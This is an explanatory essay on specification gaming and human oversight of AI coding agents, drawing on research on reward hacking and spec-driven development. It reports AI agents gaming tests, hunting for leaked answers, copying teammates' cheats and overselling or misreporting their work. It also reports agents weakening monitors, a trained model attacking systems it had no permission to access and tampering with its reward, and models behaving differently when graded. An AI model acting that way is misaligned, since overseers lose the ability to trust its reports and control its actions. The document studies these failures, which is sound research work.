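The builder in Sion and April's study wrote correct programs every time, so the study shows that the builder's tests were incomplete, not that its code and tests shared a misreading. The successful verifier was the same model as the builder, and a verifier from another company did no better than the builder's tests. The study is good evidence for separating the coder from the checker, but it doesn't show that the checker must be a person. The case for a human checker depends on who knows what was intended and who is accountable for the outcome.

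### Who answers for the result

If the shop wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can complain to the owner, who can change the rule and pay. An agent can't compensate anyone or lose its job. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) compare who is responsible under different ways of working. In ordinary team development, the programmer who wrote the code answers for it. In "vibe coding", where a developer talks to an assistant and accepts whatever seems right, responsibility becomes unclear because she signs off on code she didn't write. They propose judging the work against an agreed specification instead. Their account relies mostly on practitioners' reports, so it is better evidence of how the field sees the problem than of whether the proposal works.

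A person who is answerable for a release needs the power to stop it and evidence on which to judge it. Otherwise, they only take the blame. But managers answer for their staff's work without writing every test. Accountability is therefore a much stronger reason for people to control the goal and the decision to release than to control every measure.

### What happens when a measure leaves something out

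*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives this view its main formal support. In the paper's model, a person values L attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible level, and more of any attribute is better for her. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. She gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot improves the proxy as far as it can.

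They prove that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest level. For example, if an agent rewarded only for speed can still reduce security, it can raise its score by moving effort from security to speed, so it has not reached a final state.

For example, suppose that the value of a service is

V = √speed + √readability + √security,

and that the three levels can add up to at most 12. An even split of 4 each gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. This is the best possible result, because raising a low attribute by one unit adds more value than raising a high one. If the proxy mentions only speed, the agent ends with 12 units of speed and none of the others, which gives √12, or about 3.5.

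Skalse and colleagues showed that an inexact proxy almost always ranks some pair of policies wrongly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, fully optimizing an incomplete proxy drives everything it omits to a minimum. Under further conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large. These include, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The loss in the example is limited because no attribute can go below zero.

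Neth explains in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the starting point also matters. Suppose the service starts with only 1 unit of each attribute, for a value of 3, and the other 9 units of effort are unused. If the agent first spends those 9 units on speed, value rises to √10 + 1 + 1, or about 5.2. The agent then moves effort from readability and security to speed, and value falls to 3.5. This is far below the peak but still better than the start.

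Neth's condition for a final loss is that some omitted attribute matters so much that any state without it is worse than the starting one. A service that starts with 4 units of each attribute meets this condition, because its best result without security is two attributes at 6 units, worth about 4.9. A service that starts with 1 unit of each doesn't meet it. The model therefore gives the most reason for concern about software that already works reasonably well. It describes the long run and doesn't predict when the damage starts, so an agent that runs for only a few hours may stop before the decline begins.

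### Changing the measure in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase divided by the resources that increase uses. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level x is 1/(2√x). One of their methods includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, holds the others constant, and then selects attributes again. The table starts from an uneven split and shows each state after the agent has optimized the current proxy.

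| Attributes in the proxy | Speed | Readability | Security | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 2 | 1 | 5.41 |
| Speed and security | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5.89 |
| Speed and readability | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5.98 |

Further changes bring the value closer to 6, even though no single proxy includes all three attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, the method reaches the best state.

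If the agent doesn't hold the other attributes constant, the person has to change the proxy in time. Suppose the person starts from the same split and rewards only security, and the agent takes the effort from readability. Value rises slightly until both attributes are at 1.5 units, then falls, and once security passes 2 units, the service is worse than at the start. The agent must therefore work slowly enough for the person to change the proxy before then. It also must not waste resources or obstruct the change. Without the assumption that the agent doesn't waste resources, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

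Neth objects that the person would need to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, when she used a proxy because she couldn't do that. He suggests that she watch only whether things are getting better or worse and stop when they get worse. This demands less of her but doesn't guarantee an improvement. It would also work badly for security, since a team may not notice a weakness until someone exploits it.

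The model supports giving control of the proxy to whoever knows the true value, but it includes the assumption that this is a person. The case for human control therefore still depends on the claim that people know better than anything else what they want.

### How people keep control

People keep control by writing the goal, approving changes to it, not letting the coder control the acceptance tests (the tests used to decide whether to accept the work), and being able to veto the result.

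In specification-driven development, the team writes the goal in a specification and keeps it under version control, which records every change. Agents derive the code, tests and documentation from the specification. If the shop's owner wants to count the 30 days from delivery, she changes the specification, and the agents update everything that depends on it. In vibe coding, her reasons for the change would be only in the chat, which nobody keeps.

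Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that most evidence on spec-driven development comes from companies that sell tools for it. They interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active projects. Putting implementation details into a specification may help agents, but the specification then goes out of date more easily. The practitioners mostly described comparing the specification with the code when they completed a change, rather than continuously.

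*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that projects with better specifications tended to have fewer bugs per thousand lines of code, but the correlation was weak (−0.183). Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits (recorded changes) in the projects with the best specifications and 20.4% in those with the worst. Careful teams may simply write both better specifications and better code.

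Sion and April propose that, before any code exists, a person approves a separate "verification contract" listing what the builder's work must demonstrate. In their example, users of a document service should be able to read only the documents they own, so the contract requires evidence that no search, export or direct request ever shows one user another's documents. An agent may draft the contract. Once the person approves it, a separate verifier turns it into tests that the builder never sees. When a test fails, the builder gets an example of the wrong behaviour but not the test itself. The person reads a report of what the verifier has and hasn't established, and decides whether to release the software.

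Their study tested the separate verifier but not the contracts or reports. It gives a reason for people to see the evidence and not just a verdict, because an automatic rule that blocked any program with a failed test would have blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 cases, even after the researchers corrected a fault in their testing code.

Cuadron and Gupta tested how much a veto helps. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke more tests that had passed before. More than half of the mistakes remained after a repair. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds, so a veto helps more when it comes with a reason. The messages came from hidden tests, which people rarely have. But in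 a further experiment, rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced performance by at most 2 percentage points, so the person doesn't have to be right every time.

Some companies already divide the work this way. Davis, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, compared accounts from six firms and found that the firms tended to separate producing work from evaluating it and to leave consequential decisions to people. Docker, for instance, uses different agents to write and review code, and a person decides whether to merge it. The accounts come from the companies themselves, and although they show that this arrangement is common, they do not show that it works better.

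### The Spec Growth Engine

*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a tool that lets people choose how much judgement to delegate. A project consists of linked specification files, each stating what one part of the program must do. Ordinary code, with no language model, checks whether the program and its specifications agree and blocks changes that break the rules. Agents can write specifications and code but cannot switch off these checks.

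The tool classes adding a component as a "soft" change and changing a promise that another part relies on as a "hard" one. An agent can keep working after it makes a hard change, but the affected parts can't count as verified until a person accepts the change. If the person rejects it, the agent receives the reason, and the checks block the project until the agent undoes or revises the change.

Three switches control the delegation:

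- The draft gate decides who examines a new specification before the tool saves it. The person can do so alone, a model can review it first, or the model can save soft drafts that it is confident about.
- The delegation switch decides whether the reviewing model may accept one narrow kind of hard change on the person's behalf.
- The run switch decides who states the purpose of each part. When it is off, the person does. When it is on, an agent does, and larger questions wait for the person. In an unsupervised run, the reviewing model also answers those questions, and the person reviews its answers afterwards.

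When the run switch is off, the three draft settings and two delegation settings give six combinations. The draft gate doesn't affect runs, so a supervised run adds only two, with delegation on or off. An unsupervised run requires delegation and adds one, for a total of nine. A project's starting structure, which Grabowski calls its floor, can be either guided by a setup dialog or almost bare, which doubles the total to 18. Some combinations behave alike, because delegation has no effect when a person approves every hard change as she saves it.

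In every one of them, the goal belongs to a person. Grabowski tried the tool on a number-guessing game, using the same goal three times:

| | By hand, with help from models | Supervised run | Unsupervised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Tests | 47 | 130 | 229 |
| Running time | Not reported | 15 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Left for the person | Nothing | One question | One decision to review |

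In the version built by hand, the first code passed all 43 of its tests, but a comparison with the goal found three gaps. For example, the game was supposed to keep nothing between runs, but no test checked this. The person approved changes to the specification, and the coding agent then closed the gaps. This is one tiny project, and the same model played every role, so the reviewer was judging work produced by the same model.

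The person also wrote only part of the goal. She typed three behaviours, two permanent rules and one exclusion, and the planning model expanded these to twelve behaviours, ten rules and eight exclusions. She approved the longer version, which made it her goal.

### Bad specifications and lost time

Critics object that people specify objectives badly. The Lego reward and the faulty benchmark tests came from skilled people, and SAGA found a gap that its fixed measures had left open. Supporters of human control can accept this, because machines make such mistakes too. In a pilot for *When Requirements Interact* (2026), a model generated specifications and tests together for 3,067 programming tasks. For 73.9% of the tasks, the tests accepted wrong solutions, rejected correct ones, or both. These were unrepaired drafts for deliberately complicated tasks, so the result doesn't show that machines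 specify worse than people.

People make mistakes when they write specifications, which is a good reason to let machines criticise them. Sion and April's verifier reported at least one open question in 91.1% of the runs in which it worked from the specification before seeing any code. An engineer can answer these questions without giving up control of the goal. But she can also approve a misleading draft because it is long and fluent. One participant in the EPIC study expected that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created".

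The other objection is that human control slows development. Davis built DocAble, a system that makes documents accessible to disabled readers, with coding agents over about 20 weeks. By the end it had about 540,000 lines of production code and 1.6 million lines of tests, models, documentation and other supporting material. No one built a version without these controls, so the case doesn't show whether they slowed the project overall. Some of them replaced repeated human judgement, since 208 of the fixes came with an automatic check to catch the same mistake if it recurred.

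How much time people lose also depends on when an agent asks. If the agent asks before it writes the code, it has to wait for an answer. If it asks afterwards, the person can answer when convenient, but a rejection wastes everything built on the rejected choice. In Grabowski's runs the agent asks afterwards, and he advises people to settle the choices that would take the most work to redo before a run starts. Three of his supervised runs left two, nine and six items waiting. That is manageable for one project, but it is unclear whether people could keep pace across many.

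### Owning the goal without writing every measure

People can own a goal without writing all of its tests. To own it, they have to set or approve it, approve any change to it and be able to reject work that doesn't serve it. The stronger claim, that people must also write every measure, has much less support. Sion and April's machine verifier caught faults that the builder's tests missed, and the Red Queen machine replaced its own reviewers while people kept the anchor. Lahiri wants machines to draft formal specifications and users to check them with little effort, for instance by looking at sample tests. The shop's owner could see from one example, an order that took ten days to arrive, that the agent had started counting on the wrong day.

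Some measures involve a decision about the goal, such as whether "faster" refers to typical requests or the slowest 1%. The engineer should make that decision even if an agent writes the timing code. She can leave a measure to an agent if the same work would pass under every reasonable version of it. For example, a hundred tests for expired passwords may all follow from one rule she has approved.

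People can't rely on agents to point out every choice that belongs to them. In their sample contract for a document service, Sion and April listed as an open question whether an administrator may read everyone's documents. None of the verifiers in their study raised it.

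## Do more capable coding systems game their targets less?

How closely people need to check an agent's work depends partly on how often it games its objective, so it matters whether gaming becomes rarer as models improve. There are good reasons to expect either outcome. A more capable model should better understand what people want. If it knows why an engineer asked for a faster service, it should know that storing the answers to her recorded requests won't help her. But a more capable model is also better at search, which helps it find loopholes.

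*SpecBench* (2026) supports the first expectation. It gives coding agents long programming tasks with visible tests, then checks the finished software with held-out tests. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. Even the strongest models scored somewhat lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. The benchmark ranks capability by MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that is only a rough guide to programming skill. The gap between the two scores also includes honest mistakes, because a weak model may fit its code to the visible tests without knowing how to do better.

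*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, an older chess study, suggests the opposite. Researchers told models to win against a chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, often hacked the game by default. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

Gaming takes both ability and willingness, so a low rate can mean that either is missing, and a weak model that never games may lack the skill. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) showed 14 models code in which another agent had gamed its tests, then counted how often they copied the trick. Most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) hardly ever did, but two Qwen models did.

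### Harder problems draw more attempts

The experiment in *Coding or Cheating?* comes close to measuring willingness alone, because Gui blocked the network and removed every later version of the code, leaving the agents no answer to find. Gui gave nine models 20 repair tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each model tried each task three times, for 540 runs in total. Gui chose tasks that models solved on some attempts and failed on others, so they were near the limit of the models' abilities. The agents could read the code and propose a repair but could not edit anything.

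Gui counted an attempt as gaming if the agent looked for the developers' own fix in later versions of the project, tried to recover discarded parts of the project's history, or searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests. Gui treated routine browsing of the history and remembering the fix from training as honest. In 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model tried to game the task. The other two tasks were simple ones, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to the description of an image format.

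Gui gives no overall rate, but the results list the kinds of attempt that each model made on each task. For the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, they give these counts:

| Model | Tasks with an attempt in at least one of three runs (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4 |
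| Kimi K2.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

The counts exclude one task on which two models only inspected the installed packages, because Gui considers this an ordinary engineering response to a fault in the build system.

Newer models did not consistently make fewer attempts. Kimi K3 made some where K2.7 made none, while the two MiniMax models tied. Claude Opus 4.8 made none on the 20 tasks. Gui declines to rank the models, and small differences over ten tasks mean little. The study leaves out OpenAI's models, which did not work with its harness.

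*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) also found more gaming on harder tasks. Its tasks contain a planted shortcut, so the researchers can check whether an agent used it. Telling agents not to hack usually lowered the rate, but not to zero. One agent took the shortcut more often with a general warning (59.8%) than without one (47.7%), and still took it in 16.3% of runs when the instructions explicitly forbade it.

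The same paper shows that a model's gaming rate depends heavily on the benchmark and is not a general property of the model. Four models gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task, so honest work cannot pass. The same four gamed at most 2% on EvilGenie, another benchmark for gaming.

If models game mostly when they are stuck, results on a fixed set of tasks can mislead people about progress. Suppose an older model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and games 30% of the other 40, or 12 tasks. Its successor solves 90 honestly and games 60% of the other 10, or 6 tasks. Gaming on the benchmark would have halved, although the new model is twice as likely to game when it is stuck. If people then gave it 100 harder tasks and it solved only 60, it would game 24 of them at the same 60% rate.

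### A chess engine and an unclear instruction

Some gaming may come from instructions that a capable model could reasonably read in two ways. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play one game against a strong chess program. The prompt described the game as a test of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. A chess engine was available in the test environment, and Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final output.

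Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short definition of performing a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention chess engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine and lost all five. Five games are too few to establish that the rate fell to zero, because a model that still used the engine in 45% of games would avoid it in all five about 5% of the time. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

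Hoang then tried 41 prompt variants three times each and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Astra never used the engine with three of these five. It used the engine once when the prompt replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", and three times when the linked definition was only "Your own knowledge."

Hoang argues that a model OpenAI trained to use tools could plausibly count those tools as part of its ability, and that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. Brendan Long, a commenter, objects that a system that needs such exact wording is dangerous. An experimenter can try many phrasings to see which works, but people who use a system for practical work need to know beforehand that it will do what they intend.

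Specification gaming does not require bad faith. If the purpose was to find out how well Astra itself plays chess, winning with an engine was gaming, caused in large part by an unclear instruction. The experiment gives no good evidence that Astra knew it was breaking a rule. Astra did not mention the engine, which is a little suspicious, but it may have seen nothing to disclose.

The result casts doubt on the hope that better understanding will end gaming. Astra understood the intended meaning well enough to give up the engine and lose, but it did so only after Hoang had spelled that meaning out. That was already the more natural reading of the original prompt, since a chess test usually concerns the player's own moves. A coding agent could likewise know that an engineer wants a service that is actually faster and still optimize the number she named.

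### Copying a shortcut that the system accepted

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent can copy another's shortcut. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with problems from ImpossibleBench. One visible test in each problem expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

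In a set of experiments, most of which used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, agents in a team could open a record of their teammates' code. A program labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a separate experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. For three OpenAI models, the share of agents that cheated rose as follows:

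| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

When Luna had no accepted cheat in view, it cheated 4% of the time in the first comparison and 44% of the time in this one, so details of the setup matter a great deal. One such detail was a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents that had seen no teammate's work, 30 of 68 cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read it.

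Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. An "accepted" label seems to work as permission, while the next agent can learn the method from the code itself. A warning from an honest teammate cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents still cheated when it was labeled as accepted.

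The habit also carried over to new problems, but much less when a new agent took over. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent started with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. So not every highly capable model will copy a successful shortcut. But Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied far more often than GPT-5.5, so the result isn't enough to rank companies.

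Vaid's preprint covers only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Ordinary tasks usually have an honest way to pass, which should make copying a cheat less attractive. Still, each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the large changes in gaming came from the surroundings alone, and tests of single agents would miss them.

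### How far trained gaming spreads

Gui believes that models learn to look for leaked answers because some of their training environments leak them. Gui did not train models to test this, but other researchers have shown that training can have such an effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models in an environment that let them exploit the tests, then gave them programming problems from a separate collection. The gaming rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before training to 41% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% before reinforcement learning to 17% after it. The paper suggests that larger models are more vulnerable, but these models are too close in size to show much about scale.

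In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried something similar with a much larger model. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to reward hacking. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible example of what a real training run would produce if the company made no serious effort to prevent and detect gaming.

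Hacker-Opus gamed much more than its training tasks. To get an answer key in simulated security tests, it attacked computer systems it had no permission to access, in one case after describing the target as real. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. One of the simulations was based on a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its own reward function, and it gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader.

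The spread was limited, as Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations that lacked either a clear grader or a harmful option that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. The blog Astral Codex Ten adds that the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but that the researchers could change such answers by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

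This differs from earlier results. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, in which a model that had learned to game coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious people and sabotage work. Nobody has established why Hacker-Opus's gaming did not lead to similar behaviour. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model may treat gaming as part of getting through its training, and so have no reason to see itself as a villain in other situations.

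*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* offers a different explanation, which separates reflexes that training instilled from flexible pursuit of a reward. A reflex, such as an annoying writing style, appears everywhere, even when it no longer serves a purpose. A plan to obtain an answer key makes sense only when there is a grader to satisfy. On this account, reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use, but elaborate gaming mostly doesn't.

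Even if agents gamed only graded tasks, that would be little reassurance for software work, because tests are part of nearly every job and an agent could easily mistake a project's test suite for a grader. Qi and colleagues started with a model that never made unauthorised attacks, and additional training on flawed environments caused it to make them. A company's training environments can therefore affect gaming more than its model's general intelligence does. One of the researchers expects gaming to become harder to remove as models get smarter, though the experiment did not show this.

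### Misreported success in ordinary coding sessions

Laboratory tasks encourage gaming in a way that most daily work probably doesn't. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 coding sessions from real use. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and from Transluce's own work.

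She looked for two behaviours. "Overselling" means leading the user to believe the work is more complete or better checked than it is. "Monitor evasion" means weakening monitoring or review without permission. A session counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
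| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The widely quoted figure of about 2% therefore applies to SWE-chat. Pooling the two sources lowers the rate of severe overselling to about 1%. Neither source is a random sample of all coding work, and their rates differ so much that an industry-wide figure would be little more than a guess.

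Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged the sessions using a written rubric. Selena Zhang and her colleagues drafted the rubric with another model, ran it on 100 random sessions and revised it after checking the cases it flagged as severe. They also compared its verdicts with a small human-labelled set. During these revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case for the agent in every severe verdict, then decided whether the verdict should stand. The procedure was designed above all to avoid false accusations, so it may have missed real cases.

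The rubric compares what the agent told the user with the record of what it did. An agent that reports that all 256 tests passed is honest if the record shows they did. If it never ran them, it has oversold its work, even if it later corrects itself. A false claim counts as severe only if it is more than a misreading of the evidence. In an example from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool and got only empty replies. It then invented answers to all of them and saved them as the user's decisions.

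Overselling differs slightly from gaming a test, but it is similar when a person evaluates the work, because a false report can earn her approval without the intended result. One agent in the study removed a failing test and reported that it had finished converting the tests. A user who read only that summary would have approved incomplete work.

These sessions can't show whether better models oversell less. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* describes the data as observational, with only one system answering each prompt. If developers gave harder work to the newest model, it would look worse than it is. Selena Zhang therefore warns against comparing the models in her results.

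### One model with three time horizons

Gaming can also distort measurements of capability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks usually range from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

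When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. It counts as cheating any attempt to improve the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. How METR scored these attempts changed the estimate enormously:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
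|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of one length, with three honest successes, four cheats and three failures. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if they count as successes. The horizon would then be below that length, exactly at it or above it, respectively.

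Counting cheats as failures measures how often the model did the task as intended, but it underestimates what the model could have done if it had tried honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three resulting numbers as a robust measurement.

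This makes it harder to study how gaming changes with capability. A researcher who plotted gaming against time horizons could place Sol, which cheats a lot, at 11 hours, which is unremarkable, or at more than 270, which is exceptional. The comparison needs a measure of capability that gaming doesn't affect. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

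### Comparing model generations

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), the closest thing to a direct answer so far, looked for gaming by successive models on five benchmarks. It compared each company's models only on tasks that all of them had apparently passed. It reported confirmed violations separately from unearned passes that lacked clear evidence of deliberate exploitation. Violations generally became more common with each release until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, when the rates dropped.

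In this pattern, gaming neither rises nor falls steadily with capability. The drop may reflect better training, better understanding or both. But the researchers did not equalise the models' access to the internet or to the projects' histories, so part of the drop could come from what each model was able to find. The selection rule also excludes every task that an older model failed, so it may leave out much of the hardest work, on which models are most likely to game.

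Second-hand figures for Anthropic's models also suggest a decline. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's system card, Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were prompted not to hack, the rates fell to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

A falling rate of gaming can also mean that models have learned when to avoid it. OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" for a model that adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards, and notes that several frontier models reason openly about this during training. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests without being better aligned than Sol. METR found Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and warns that a successor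 with much less visible misbehaviour might only have become better at avoiding detection.

Researchers could settle the question by giving several generations of models from each company the same new tasks, with the same tools, instructions and number of attempts. Each task would contain a shortcut whose use the researchers could verify without relying on what a model writes about its motives. People would check a sample of flagged and unflagged runs without knowing which model had produced them.

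The comparison would need results from two sets of tasks. A fixed set would show how often customers could expect gaming if they kept giving the new model their old work. A second set, chosen for each model so that it can solve the tasks honestly about half the time, would show how models behave near their limits. Researchers would have to measure that honest success rate in an environment without shortcuts, because gaming would otherwise distort the difficulty scale, as it distorted Sol's time horizon.

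The experiment should also vary the instructions. Some runs would leave the intended method unstated, as in the original chess prompt, while others would specify it or forbid the shortcut. If newer models gamed less only under the clearer instructions, they would have become more obedient but no better at inferring intent. The researchers could also add sessions that look like ordinary work and have no visible grader, to see whether the models behave well only when tested.

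Studies would need far larger samples than most now use. Distinguishing a gaming rate of 10% from one of 5% with reasonable confidence takes about 430 independent attempts per model, while Gui ran 60. Even then, a lower rate in a newer model could come from its training environments rather than its capability. To separate the two, companies would have to train versions of the same model, at more than one size, on repaired and unrepaired environments. If the larger versions gamed less on tasks of matched difficulty after identical training, the effect of better understanding would outweigh that of stronger search. The opposite would be true if they gamed more.

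## What happened when systems set or judged their own goals

Repairing faulty training environments leaves people in charge of how success is measured. If a system corrects the measure instead, it may learn to game whatever evaluates its corrections.

### How a EURISKO heuristic inflated its own score

EURISKO, the self-modifying program from the 1980s, chose which ideas to work on. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, gave each concept a record with named slots. He stored the program's heuristics (rules of thumb) in the same form, so heuristics could create and change other heuristics. A slot called Worth held a score of up to 1000, and EURISKO used heuristics with high scores more often.

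Lenat tested the program on Traveller, a game in which players build fleets of warships. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that the Worth of a weapon called the Energy Gun fell from 500 to 100, while the Worth of more valuable weapons rose. New fleets had to beat earlier ones, so these scores were based partly on results.

EURISKO's heuristics earned their scores indirectly, through credit for what they had created. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. The programmers found that H59 added its own name to the discoverers of any new conjecture with a high score.

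H59, a heuristic in EURISKO, had tampered with the record its score depended on. LessWrong's entry on EURISKO compares such heuristics to viruses. Lenat often left the program running overnight and removed errors and unpromising heuristics in the morning. But deleting one bad heuristic didn't stop the program from inventing another like it, and he eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of EURISKO could not modify.

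### A novelty reward and some animated flowers

A system can also influence the measure used to judge it without editing any records. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Peter Whidden trained to play the adventure game Pokémon Red. A player may take tens of thousands of actions before achieving anything important, so Whidden rewarded the agent for reaching screens it had not seen before.

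His program stored reduced copies of earlier screens and compared each new screen with them. If we set the reward for a new screen at 1, the rule was

r = 1 if the smallest distance d(x, xᵢ) is greater than ε, and r = 0 otherwise,

where x is the current screen, the xᵢ are the stored ones and ε is a threshold. Whidden fixed this rule, but the agent's movements determined which screens it had already stored and therefore what would earn a reward next.

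The reward got the agent out of the first room and into the starting town. There it stopped exploring and stayed in a spot with animated flowers, moving water and people walking about, because their changing combinations kept producing screens that the program counted as new. Unlike Lehman and Stanley's maze, this spot could produce trivial differences almost endlessly.

Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold. Suppose the flowers change the screen by up to 4 units, while walking into a new street changes it by 20. A threshold of 3 rewards both, but a threshold of 10 rewards only the street. The higher threshold also gives no reward for small changes that matter, such as a new line of text with a useful hint.

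Dharna and colleagues note that an agent that saw only that flowers were present, not their exact pixels, would not have had this problem, but might have found another way to trigger novelty at that level of description. Whidden could see the problem by watching the game. It would be much harder to see in an agent exploring a large software project.

### False labels in ACES

ACES, a generator of programming puzzles, chooses its own tasks more literally. In *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (2023), Pourcel, Colas and colleagues describe a puzzle as a short test program that accepts or rejects a proposed solution. They gave ACES a list of 20 skills, such as recursion and hashing, with about 21,700 permitted combinations. In each round, ACES picks a combination as its goal, and a language model tries to write puzzles that need those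 skills.

ACES measures difficulty by having another language model attempt each puzzle 50 times. If the model succeeds s times, the puzzle scores

F = 100 × (1 − s/50),

and ACES discards it if s is zero. A puzzle solved 5 times therefore scores 90. To measure variety, a labelling model lists the skills that each puzzle needs, and ACES stores the puzzle under that combination.

In early experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles with descriptions that wrongly listed the requested skills as necessary. The labelling model repeated these errors. ACES then stored easy puzzles under rare combinations of skills. It drew heavily on these combinations when choosing examples for later rounds, so the misleading descriptions spread. Dharna and colleagues say this happened in a trial that began with only three puzzles, and that the archive appeared to contain a wide range of sophisticated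 problems.
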